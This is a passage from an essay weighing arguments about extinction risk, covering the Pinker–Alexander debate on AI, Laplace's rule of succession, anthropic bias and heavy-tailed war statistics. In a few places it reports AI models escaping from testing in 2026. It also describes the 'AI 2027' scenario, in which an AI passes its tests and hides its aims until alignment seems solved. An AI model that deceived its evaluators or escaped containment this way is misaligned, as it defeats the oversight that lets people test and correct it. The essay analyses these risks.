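His evidence that alarm leads to despair is weaker. It includes a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century also agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones. The survey found that these attitudes go together, but not that one causes the other. Torres reports the opposite experience, in which fear for the future is the greatest motive for trying to improve it. Neither a survey of this kind nor one person's experience can establish which reaction is more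 common.

The argument between Pinker and Torres became bitter. Torres attacked the book's scholarship in the magazine *Salon*, and the biologist Jerry Coyne published Pinker's reply on his blog, in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). Some of the complaints were justified. Pinker quotes Eric Zencey on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking", and Zencey told Torres that the words were accurate but "taken completely out of context". A commenter on *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* found Torres's critique uncharitable but excellent on the common fallacies about extinction risk. The misused quotation is a reason to check Pinker's other sources, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

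### What Pinker and Alexander disagree about

The exchange of autumn 2026 was mostly about intelligence. On September 20 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later, saying that debates reward clever put-downs and reduce a complicated question to two sides. He apologized for any offense but repeated that most scenarios of AI doom are "preposterous". Alexander replied on October 6, and Pinker answered with the long essay of November 23.

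Pinker has two older arguments that AI will not wipe people out. The first is that fear of AI confuses intelligence with the desire for power. The two go together in humans because of how humans evolved, but engineers can design a mind without that desire. The second is that accidents, such as an AI destroying the world by following a badly worded order literally, are implausible. People would have to be clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and the machine would have to be able to rewire brains but unable to understand what people meant.

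The second argument has a gap, because an AI could fully understand what its makers wanted and still pursue something else. People, for example, know that a taste for sweetness evolved because sugar is a source of energy, but they still drink diet soda. The first argument is stronger, but it shows only that a designer could leave out the desire for power. It doesn't show that designers know how to do so, or that an AI with some other goal would never find power useful.

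In his September letter, Pinker added that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extended from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He wrote that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander answers that he needs no special theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why improvement should stop just short of the human level. He adds that abilities tend to rise together in AI, as they do in people and even in rats. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts.

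Alexander then turns the argument about failed predictions against Pinker. In 2019 Pinker wrote that an artificial general intelligence able to displace humans was "a sci-fi fantasy". In 2022 the two men took part in a discussion of whether larger language models would keep improving. Pinker was among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, according to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 answered the trophy question easily. In 2023 Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". By October 2026 Alexander could point to an OpenAI model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

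If failed predictions count against people who warn of doom, they must also count against people who said AI would stall. Alexander is clearly right about this. But Pinker was wrong about what AI would be able to do, which is a different question from whether it will kill anyone. A person could have predicted every advance since GPT-2 and still think extinction very unlikely.

Pinker's remaining objections concern the reasoning from capable AI to extinction. In 2023 he complained that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning, adding "one dubious assumption after another" (quoted in *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). Later in his dispute with Alexander, according to the satirical summary *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), Pinker dismisses numerical odds of extinction as "moods with decimal points" and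 regards AI's dependence on chips and electricity that humans produce as a form of insurance. Alexander expects people to hand over that power themselves. Robbins also notes that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it.

None of these objections depends on trends in welfare, such as the two-century fall in child mortality. By November 2026 the dispute was almost entirely about how AI works and how people will treat it.

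### Russell's chicken

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell described the danger of trusting a pattern. A farmer feeds a chicken every day, and the chicken comes to expect food whenever it sees him, but one day he wrings its neck. Nassim Taleb retold the story in *The Black Swan* (2007) with a turkey that eats well for a thousand days before Thanksgiving and has the most evidence of the farmer's kindness on the last day.

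The story illustrates the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Any argument from past to future assumes that the future will resemble the past. The only evidence for that assumption is that it has held so far, and relying on this evidence requires the same assumption.

Pinker anticipates the objection in *Enlightenment Now*, where he imagines pessimists comparing humanity to a man who has fallen off a roof and says "so far so good" as he passes each floor. The comparison is a little unfair to optimists, because it assumes that disaster is coming. The turkey story has the same weakness, since whoever tells it already knows the turkey will be killed for Thanksgiving. If people treated every long run of good fortune as a reason for fear, they could not learn from experience or even expect the sun to rise.

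The turkey should have asked why the farmer was feeding it. The daily meals and the slaughter had the same cause, his wish to eat it, so the meals were never evidence that he would spare it. Similarly, we can ask whether the cause of human progress could also produce the disaster. With AI it plausibly could, because the growing power to understand and change the world that gave people vaccines and better wheat also makes advanced AI possible.

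"AI 2027" describes such a case. In the version that ends in extinction, the AI first provides cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and unprecedented stability. Every series in the mortality record would look better than ever in the final months. Good news therefore can't count against this scenario, because the scenario predicts it. This is a weakness in the scenario as well as in the argument from progress, because a theory that fits both good and bad news gains no support from either. People who believe it need another kind of evidence.

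### When a trend supports a forecast

A trend is a reason to expect more of the same if its causes continue and people can correct their mistakes after making them.

A trend continues only if its causes do, and child mortality is an example. It fell because of vaccines, clean water, better food and rising incomes, and it will keep falling where people keep those things. The decline slowed after governments cut health aid, as one would expect when part of the cause is removed. Someone who had only extrapolated from past data would not have predicted the slowdown.

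Investigators study every airliner crash, and manufacturers and regulators then change designs and rules, so later flights are slightly safer. Many technologies became safe this way, which supports Pinker's second premise. But this method only works after an accident has happened, and only if people survive to study it.

Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of a serious failure each year, and engineers learn enough from each failure to halve that chance. If a failure kills a hundred people, the annual risk falls to 2.5% after the first failure and 1.25% after the second. If a failure kills everyone, no one is left to learn from it, so the annual risk stays at 5% for as long as people survive, and their chance of surviving 20 years is only 36% (0.95²⁰). The engineers are equally skilled and willing to learn in both cases.

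Both conditions hold reasonably well for most harms from AI. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice or a program leaks private data, its makers can find the fault and fix it. Extinction fails the second condition by definition. The argument from progress can still apply indirectly if smaller failures happen first and people learn from them how to prevent extinction.

AI models escaped from testing in summer 2026, and the escapes are evidence for both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic discovered and disclosed them, which Pinker can reasonably count as a timely warning. But he had also doubted that people would let a powerful AI out of their control before they understood it, and these models reached real computer systems while their makers were still testing them.

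"AI 2027" assumes that small failures will not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. The AI in its scenario passes its tests and waits until "it looks like alignment was solved", so the warnings stop shortly before the catastrophe. Whether a real system could do this depends on how AI works.

The argument from progress would have misled people about nuclear weapons. In 1938, Europeans could have looked back on decades of falling child mortality and a long list of failed prophecies and concluded that physics would not produce a weapon able to destroy a city in seconds. Such a weapon destroyed Hiroshima seven years later. Child mortality continued to fall after that, while countries built more of the weapons that could have ended the trend.

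## Turning a record of survival into a probability

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years without dying out. One way to estimate the yearly risk of extinction from this record is to treat the risk as unknown and work out which values would make such a record likely. This is better than dividing the number of extinctions by the number of years, which gives a risk of zero. Zero can't be right, because every species that has died out had the same record of survival until the end.

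### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published the oldest rule of this kind, the rule of succession, in 1774. If an event has not happened in n trials, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that it happens in the next one. After ten trials without the event, the chance is 1 in 12.

Laplace's rule assumes that the event has the same chance in every trial, that no trial affects another, and that every chance from 0% to 100% is equally plausible before the trials begin. The average of these chances is 50%. If the true chance is p, the probability of n trials in a row without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, so each trial without it makes high values of p less plausible. Weighting every value of p by (1 − p)ⁿ and averaging again gives 1/(n + 2). Adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without, and then taking the event's frequency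 gives the same result. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) explains that the imaginary event keeps the estimate from falling to zero.

Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. He believed the Earth was about 5,000 years old, which meant the sun had risen 1,826,213 times, so his rule gave a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that it would not rise tomorrow. He immediately added that this figure was only for someone who knew nothing about why the sun rises. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that many critics ignored this warning and rejected the rule because the number was absurd.

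Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without killing everyone, so the rule gives a chance of 1 in 83, or 1.2%, that they will do so in the next year. But this number depends heavily on choices that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons, such as how long a period counts as one trial. Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a two-thirds chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other treats it as ten one-year trials and gets a chance of 11/21, or about 52%. Their answers differ because one assumes that every chance of an earthquake per decade is equally plausible, while the other assumes this about the chance per year.

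Sevilla and Erdil solve this by treating time as continuous. After T years without an event, the chance of another t years without it is T/(T + t), whatever unit of time is used. This formula always gives a 50% chance that the event will happen before the record doubles in length. The public has used AI chatbots widely for four years, since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the formula would give a 50% chance that chatbots will kill everyone within the next four. The formula alone doesn't justify believing this, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that it works especially badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

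The estimate also depends on whether the event might be impossible. Laplace's assumptions give "this will never happen" a probability of zero from the start, and no amount of evidence can raise it. In the nineteenth century Augustus De Morgan worked out that, on these assumptions, after 100 cases without an exception the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all being the same. The statistician Harold Jeffreys complained that such low confidence "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

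The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a remedy in 1932, and *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) reconstructs it. Haldane gave a 50% probability to the event being impossible and applied Laplace's assumptions to the other 50%. The chance that the event happens in the next trial is then 1/(n + 2)². For nuclear weapons, the same record now gives 1 in 6,889 instead of 1 in 83. Haldane's idea is reasonable for a single cause such as nuclear weapons, which may be unable to kill everyone, but it makes no sense for extinction from all causes, because humanity will certainly die out one day.

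### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) asks how high the natural risk of extinction could be before survival until today would be very unlikely. This method avoids the need to choose a starting assumption. Natural risks include asteroids, volcanoes, diseases that arise without human help, and any others that nobody has thought of yet.

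If the risk is μ in every year, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − μ)ᵀ. When μ is small, this is almost exactly e^(−μT). To find the risk that would leave humanity only a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years, set the expression equal to 0.1 and solve for μ:

e^(−200,000μ) = 0.1, so μ = 2.303 ÷ 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year

The number 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10. For a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, the logarithm is 13.8 and the risk is about 1 in 14,000 a year. Any higher risk would make humanity's survival an even greater stroke of luck. The ceiling falls if the record starts earlier:

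| Start of the record | Years of survival | Yearly risk that leaves a 10% chance of surviving | Yearly risk that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

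The bound for the whole genus is the tightest but also the least reliable. Modern humans have existed for only a small part of those two million years, and the genus survived even though several other human species died out.

All these figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower. The 10% is the probability of surviving this long if the risk were exactly 1 in 87,000, not the probability that the risk is higher than that. The philosopher Teruji Thomas points out in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that someone who started with strong reasons to believe in a high risk could still believe in it after considering the record of survival.

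Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their upper limits on natural extinction risk against the lifespans of mammal species and other human species, and against the frequency of mass extinctions and of natural disasters that might kill everyone. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Supereruptions are the only apparent exception, with an estimated frequency of one every 17,000 years, but people survived the largest eruption of the past two million years, so such events do not usually cause extinction. Because these sources agree, it is hard to defend an estimate of natural extinction risk much above 1 in 87,000 a year.

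### Risks that our ancestors did not face

The calculation works only for risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore exclude nuclear weapons and human-caused climate change, and they warn against dismissing future dangers from biotechnology and AI.

A long record of survival can easily hide a recent danger. If the yearly risk of extinction had been zero until 1945 and 1% ever since, humanity would have had a 44% chance of reaching 2026 (0.99⁸¹), so its survival would be no surprise. Yet averaged over 200,000 years, the risk would be only about 1 in 250,000 a year, well below the ceiling.

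For a new danger, the record has to start when the danger did. The 10% test then gives much weaker results:

| Danger | Years of survival | Yearly risk that leaves a 10% chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 200,000 | 0.001% |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 | 2.8% |
| Widely used AI chatbots | 4 | 44% |

Surviving four years with chatbots is evidence against a yearly extinction risk of 50%, but nobody had proposed a risk that high. At a constant 1% a year, roughly Evan Hubinger's 10% within a decade, there was a 96% chance of surviving the past four years. Someone who thought in 2022 that this risk and no risk were equally likely should now be 49% confident in the risk, down from 50%. Humanity would have to survive for about 219 years before the 10% test could exclude Hubinger's rate.

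Even this gives the record too much weight. Hubinger expects most of the danger to come from later systems, and today's chatbots may be as poor a guide to them as gunpowder was to the hydrogen bomb. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends counting only from the time when an event became much more likely, which arguably leaves advanced AI with no record yet.

The long record is still useful for dangers that are partly natural. Anyone who says that a naturally occurring disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone each year has to explain how modern conditions, such as air travel, made the danger at least 14 times greater than it was for our ancestors, or 870 times greater under the tightest bound. No such comparison is possible for AI, because it has no earlier natural counterpart.

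### Can survivors trust their own record?

A more basic worry about all these calculations is the observer selection effect, a bias that arises because nobody would be here to do them if humanity had died out. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) warned in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's long survival gives a "false sense of security". Even if cosmic disasters destroyed most planets quickly, all observers would live on planets that had escaped.

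Tegmark and Bostrom got around the problem by using the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters that wipe out whole regions of space were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier, before the disasters reached them. The Earth's late formation therefore suggests that such disasters strike any given place no more than about once in a billion years. They add that this bound does not cover dangers that people create, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes.

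In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) tried to calculate how much a record of survival understates risk. ("Anthropic" here means "relating to the existence of observers" and doesn't refer to the company.) Suppose a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in each million years and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have no eruption in a given million years, and people survive on all of them. The other 500 have one, and people survive on only 50. Of the 550 planets with survivors, 50 have had an eruption. Survivors who relied on their own history would therefore put the chance at about 9% instead of 50%, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5.

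The factor grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. If an eruption always killed everyone, anyone alive to look would find none in the past, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in probabilities based on history for such events. If they are right, we could infer very little about the risk of extinction from 200,000 years of survival.

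#### How the 2019 paper tests for the bias

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues addressed this objection by modeling the time humans need to become able to study their own past, for example by developing language, writing and science. If this takes a very long time, anyone who can ask the question will have a long record of survival behind them, even if the risk of extinction is high.

In the simplest model, the ability arises by a single chance event that is equally likely in any year. The bias is then small, however rare the event. The 1 in 14,000 ceiling rises to 1 in 12,000 at most, and the 1 in 87,000 ceiling to about 1 in 53,000. This is because, when extinction usually comes quickly, the few humans who develop science in time must do so unusually early. Their record of survival would be short, perhaps a thousand years, compared with our 200,000.

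Allowing for several steps, or for a chance that rises over time, makes the bias larger but usually not by much. The record becomes useless only if science takes close to 200,000 years to arrive, with almost no chance of arriving sooner. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia. A gap that large suggests that the timing could vary widely.

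#### Thomas's reply

Thomas goes further and argues that there is no bias to correct. He compares two studies of whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart. In the first, a researcher seeks out 100-year-olds who follow the diet. The fact that none has had a fatal heart attack is no evidence for the diet, because anyone who had would not have reached 100. In the second, the researcher picks young people who follow the diet at random. If they all reach 100, their survival is excellent evidence for the diet. Thomas thinks humanity's record is more like the second study, because nobody chose the Earth for having survived.

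An invented example shows where the factor of 5.5 is misleading. A million dangerous planets each have a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption in each of eleven periods, and a million safer planets each have a 1 in 11 chance. On both kinds of planet, people have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| People survive all eleven periods | 1,393 | about 391,000 |
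| People survive and count exactly one eruption | 537 | about 38,600 |
| Share of survivors who count exactly one | 39% | 10% |

Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors on a dangerous planet are about four times as likely to count exactly one eruption as survivors on a safer planet. But there are about 280 times as many safer planets with survivors, so someone who counts one eruption in eleven periods is about 72 times as likely to be on a safer planet as on a dangerous one. The simple estimate from history, 1 in 11, is therefore correct. Thomas calls the mistake of leaving out the number of planets a form of base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common each possibility was to begin with.

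Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who watches the Earth from a planet with no risk of extinction. Jill could have seen humanity die out, so her observations have no survivor bias, and she would estimate the risk in the ordinary way. An Earthling named Jack knows the same facts about the Earth. Thomas sees no reason why Jack should reach a different answer just because he could not have lived to see humanity die out.

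This argument seems right, but it relies on a contested assumption. Thomas holds that people should match their credences to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Some philosophers instead reason as if they did not yet know which person they are, and they can reach very different conclusions. An example is the doomsday argument, which holds that if humanity had a long and populous future, we would be surprisingly early among all humans, so humanity's future is probably short. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a version of this argument to put the yearly risk of global catastrophe above 0.2%.

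For natural risks, the dispute makes little practical difference. If Thomas is right, the ceilings on risk don't change, and in the simplest model of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, the ceilings rise by less than a factor of two. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still accepts the anthropic shadow and thinks it shortens the Earth's expected habitable time by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, but this leaves at least millions of years. Turchin worries more that people might set off a natural catastrophe that is long overdue. For AI the dispute matters even less, because a four-year record is weak evidence with or without a correction.

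### What near misses add

In a survival record, a quiet year and a year that almost ended in nuclear war count equally as evidence of safety. Martin Hellman, an engineer who has written on the risk of nuclear war, compares this to tossing a coin and noting only heads or tails. If the coin teeters on its edge before landing on tails, an observer learns that heads was a real possibility. Hellman describes the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as such a toss. President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

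Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare nuclear and natural risks using Kennedy's one-in-three odds of nuclear war in 1962. If such a war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction that year was 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest upper bound on the annual risk from natural causes. Both inputs are guesses, however, and 1962 was an exceptionally dangerous year.

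Simply counting near misses barely changes the estimated yearly chance of nuclear war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war. None did, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 62 chance that the next one will. With 60 incidents in the 73 years from 1945 to 2018, that comes to about 1.3% a year. Applying the rule to the 73 years without a nuclear war instead gives 1 in 75, which is also about 1.3%.

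The most useful details of each incident are how close it came to war and what stopped it. A reliable safeguard will probably work again, but luck may not. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* finds that individuals, rather than deterrence, prevented nuclear use on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. *Less Hollywood more car crash*, from the Cambridge research center CRASSH, is a little more reassuring about any single incident, because calm people tend to prevent escalation at each stage. But after so many near misses, it considers even a low chance of the next one escalating uncomfortably high.

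People can also exaggerate how close a near miss came to war. In a 2021 conversation quoted in *Nuclear war anthropics*, the podcast host Julia Galef told Toby Ord, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, that she would have given many of these incidents a 25% chance of leading to nuclear war. Ten such incidents would leave only about a 6% chance of avoiding war (0.75¹⁰). Galef concluded that her estimates might be wrong, and Ord agreed that such judgments are easy to get wrong.

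Some readers wondered whether observer selection could explain the apparent luck instead. One commenter pointed out that most nuclear wars would leave survivors, which is a good reason to doubt this explanation. If wars had been as likely as Galef's figures imply, many observers should be living after one.

A peaceful record should lower a firmly held estimate of risk less than a tentative one. *Datasets that change the odds you exist* (Dynomight, 2024) starts in 1962 with a 4% chance each year of a crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis and a 25% chance that such a crisis leads to nuclear war, which together give a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. After 62 years without nuclear war, someone who was very unsure of the 1% should lower it to about 0.64%, while someone who was nearly certain should lower it only to 0.986%. Dynomight thinks the uncertain starting point is more reasonable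 because international politics is too complicated for anyone to know the risk precisely.

Because the record is so short, near misses may be better evidence about AI than survival is. The clearest candidates are the escapes of AI models from testing in summer 2026. They are strong evidence that containment can fail, which can't be learned from counting years without extinction. But an escaped model would still have to overcome many other obstacles to kill everyone, and the escapes didn't test most of them.

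## Allowing for catastrophes larger than any in the record

The record of survival leaves out the Black Death, the world wars and every other disaster that had survivors. The worst disaster so far is probably not the worst possible, so there is good reason to consider larger ones. Researchers have found that the sizes of past disasters follow rough patterns, and extending a pattern is one way to estimate how often something worse will happen.

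### Heavy tails

Nobody is twice as tall as the average adult, so a few hundred measurements give a good estimate of average height. The average number of deaths per war is much harder to estimate because the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme wars account for much of the total. Researchers often describe heavy tails with a power law, a rule under which each tenfold increase in an event's size makes it rarer by a constant factor.

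In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019) imagines Americans' heights following a power law with the same average as today, about 1.7 meters. Some 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone sampling people at random would find many tiny people in a row, then a giant who sharply raised the average.

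An invented world shows how this can mislead. It has one disaster a year. Of these disasters, 90% kill 1,000 people, 9% kill 10,000, 0.9% kill 100,000, and so on up to a one-in-a-million disaster that kills a billion. The six smaller sizes each add 900 deaths a year to the average (10,000 × 9%, for example), and the largest adds 1,000:

6 × 900 + 1,000 = 6,400 deaths a year

People who live there and know only their own history would usually calculate a lower figure:

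| Length of record | Largest disaster in a typical record | Average deaths a year in that record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 100,000 deaths | 2,800 |
| 1,000 years | 1 million deaths | 3,700 |
| 10,000 years | 10 million deaths | 4,600 |

About 90% of centuries give an average that is too low. Most of the others include a disaster that kills at least a million people, which makes the average much too high.

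Wars may have a heavy tail because their intensity can multiply or shrink many times over from year to year. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) examined yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. A war was about as likely to become ten or even a hundred times deadlier the following year as to become that much less deadly. A few wars escalate repeatedly and become enormous. Very large civil wars tended to become less deadly, while wars between states remained at risk of escalating, though only 18 wars between states in the data lasted long enough to show any change from year to year. Marco Marani and colleagues (2021) found that epidemics also have a heavy tail, and that the number of epidemics per year has varied greatly over time.

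### The dispute over the decline of war

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argued that almost every kind of violence has declined. One chapter covers the "Long Peace", the historian John Gaddis's name for the period since 1945, in which wars between great powers and between developed countries became extremely rare. Nassim Taleb replied in 2012 that this peace was a statistical illusion. His *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)* compares the drop in deaths after 1945 to an optical illusion, because almost any period looks calm after an event as extreme as World War II.

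Pinker, in *Fooled by Belligerence*, answered that his book describes the past and repeatedly denies that major wars have become impossible. He thinks luck is an unlikely explanation because so much else changed at the same time. Countries almost stopped conquering territory, drafted fewer soldiers and spent a smaller share of their income on armies, and developed countries stopped planning for war with one another. He does not claim that the world is safer overall, because wars could have become less likely even though the worst imaginable war had become worse.

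This evidence is relevant, but some of it is less convincing now. Pinker thought wars such as a Russian invasion in Europe had become less likely, and ten years later Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Conquest is therefore still possible, although one war can't show that his probability was wrong.

#### Two thousand years of conflict

Taleb and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo then carried out a much fuller analysis in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). They collected data on 565 conflicts that each killed more than 3,000 people, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in AD 60 to the war against Islamic State. They scaled the deaths in each conflict to the world population of 2015, so that a conflict that killed 1% of humanity counts equally in any century.

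Among the largest conflicts, those ten times deadlier were only about four times rarer. If that pattern continued without limit, the average number of deaths would be infinite, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore capped deaths at 7.2 billion. For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people on the scaled measure, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths, but they estimate the true average at 36.9 million. At other thresholds, the estimated average is 1.85 to 2.88 times the recorded one, so allowing for conflicts larger than any in the record roughly doubles or triples the expected toll of a large conflict.

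Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the frequency of large conflicts since 1500. Wars that killed at least five million people, without scaling deaths to today's population, came 93 years apart on average. If such wars occur at random, there is a 52% chance of going 60 years without one, so a gap that long is unsurprising. In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, a later version for historians, they recall that H. T. Buckle announced the steady decline of war in 1858, after nearly forty years of peace, and that the following century was the deadliest in history.

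The same work calls Pinker incoherent for claiming that violence has dropped while leaving open the risk of extreme wars, since those wars largely determine the average. This is a fair objection to any claim about how many deaths we should expect in future, but it does not affect Pinker's claim about how many people have died.

#### Clauset's test

In 2018 Clauset tested whether the calm since World War II differs from what chance would produce. He used 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and counted only deaths in battle. He called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

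Clauset then simulated many alternative histories in which nothing changed in 1945. He kept the real starting dates but gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole list. Of these histories, 62% had a 64-year stretch with five or fewer large wars, so the actual postwar peace is an ordinary result. The burst of ten large wars between 1914 and 1939 was less ordinary, but 11% of the histories had a burst at least as bad.

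The long peace since WWII would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018). Clauset calculates that even with no large wars after 2003, the peace would become significant only a few decades sooner.

Clauset's test counts deaths without dividing by population. The world had roughly six times as many people in 2003 as in 1823, so a constant number of deaths means a much lower risk for each person. Clauset accepts this in the Nautilus interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, and sees no conflict between his result and Pinker's basic claim that each person has become less likely to die in war.

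Clauset also looked for a change only in 1945. The statisticians Céline Cunen and Nils Lid Hjort instead estimated the date of a change from the data, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. Using the 51 largest wars on the same list, they found the clearest change in 1965, during the Vietnam War, with smaller wars afterward. The evidence was suggestive but not conclusive.

The economist Michael Spagat makes a more basic objection in Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015). He argues that Cirillo and Taleb treat every war from Roman times to the nuclear age as the product of one unchanging process, and that only counts of huge wars could change their minds. Such wars are so rare that the counts could take centuries to reveal a large improvement. Spagat therefore thinks people should also consider other evidence, such as the spread of democracy and trade.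 Cirillo and Taleb deny assuming that a single process generates all conflicts. However, their test for a trend does start by assuming a constant rate of large wars, and Spagat is right that a test this weak cannot show that nothing changed. Clauset similarly concedes that his results rule out only a dramatic shift.

### Steinhardt's counts

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt counted wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. He found 11 since 1500, which implies a chance of about 2% a year. He also found that a catastrophe's chance is roughly inversely proportional to the share of humanity it kills, so one that kills at least 10% should be ten times rarer, with a chance of about 0.2% a year.

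No catastrophe since 1500 has killed 10% of humanity, so the second figure comes from the rule rather than from recent cases. A draft of the post, Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists all 17 catastrophes in his full record, which begins in 230 BCE. The list makes it possible to check the rule:

| Share of humanity killed | Full record: predicted | Full record: actual | Since 1500: predicted | Since 1500: actual |
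|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 17 (starting point) | 17 | 11 (starting point) | 11 |
| At least 2% | 8.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| At least 10% | 1.7 | 2 | 1.1 | 0 |

The rule fits the full record fairly well for catastrophes that killed at least 10%, of which there are two, the Black Death (27%) and the Plague of Justinian (15%). Since 1500, however, only World War II and the influenza of 1918 have killed at least 2%. If the rule were correct, the chance of seeing so few would be about 3%. Very large catastrophes may therefore be rarer than the rule implies.

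The death counts are also unreliable. Steinhardt took them from Wikipedia, and he suspects that historians missed many early disasters. His list includes the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, with 13 million deaths, but Cirillo and Taleb warn that the true number could be a tenth of that. The estimate relies on tax records, and the recorded population may have fallen because the rebellion left fewer officials to count people. The list omits China's famine of 1959–61, though the common estimate of 30 million deaths is almost exactly 1% of the people then alive.

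Steinhardt also looked at extinctions of other species. At the usual rate of about one extinction per species per million years, 40,000 years should eliminate around 4% of species. Between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, 168 of 493 species of mammals heavier than 10 kilograms died out, or 34%. The rate was highest among the largest animals, with 79% of species over a metric ton disappearing. Steinhardt relies on a review that identifies humans as the main cause in many parts of the world, with climate change contributing. The average extinction rate is a poor guide to what happens when a new and very capable species arrives.

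### From 1% of humanity to everyone

Steinhardt's post stops at catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity, but his rule is easy to extend:

- At least 1% of humanity: 2% a year
- At least 10%: 0.2% a year
- Everyone: 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000

Over a century, the last figure gives about a 2% chance of extinction. It is about 17 times the ceiling on natural extinction risk, 1 in 87,000 a year, inferred from humanity's 200,000 years of survival. Either the pattern breaks down before it reaches disasters that kill everyone, or modern conditions have made such disasters far more dangerous.

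Clauset tried a similar extrapolation for war. If the pattern of the past two centuries continued, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths would be 1,339 years. He told Nautilus that nobody should use this figure as a prediction. Human history is long enough that a war this large would probably have happened already under that pattern. None has, so he infers that the pattern cannot have held throughout the past.

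Extrapolation becomes especially unreliable near the size of the world's population. A power law gives some probability to disasters that kill twice as many people as exist. If all of these impossible disasters count as extinctions, the risk is 1 in 5,000 a year. Cirillo and Taleb instead use a formula that rescales death tolls so that one equal to the whole population becomes infinite. Under their formula, a war can kill nearly everyone, but the probability that it kills everyone is zero because of the mathematics, not because of any fact about how wars end.

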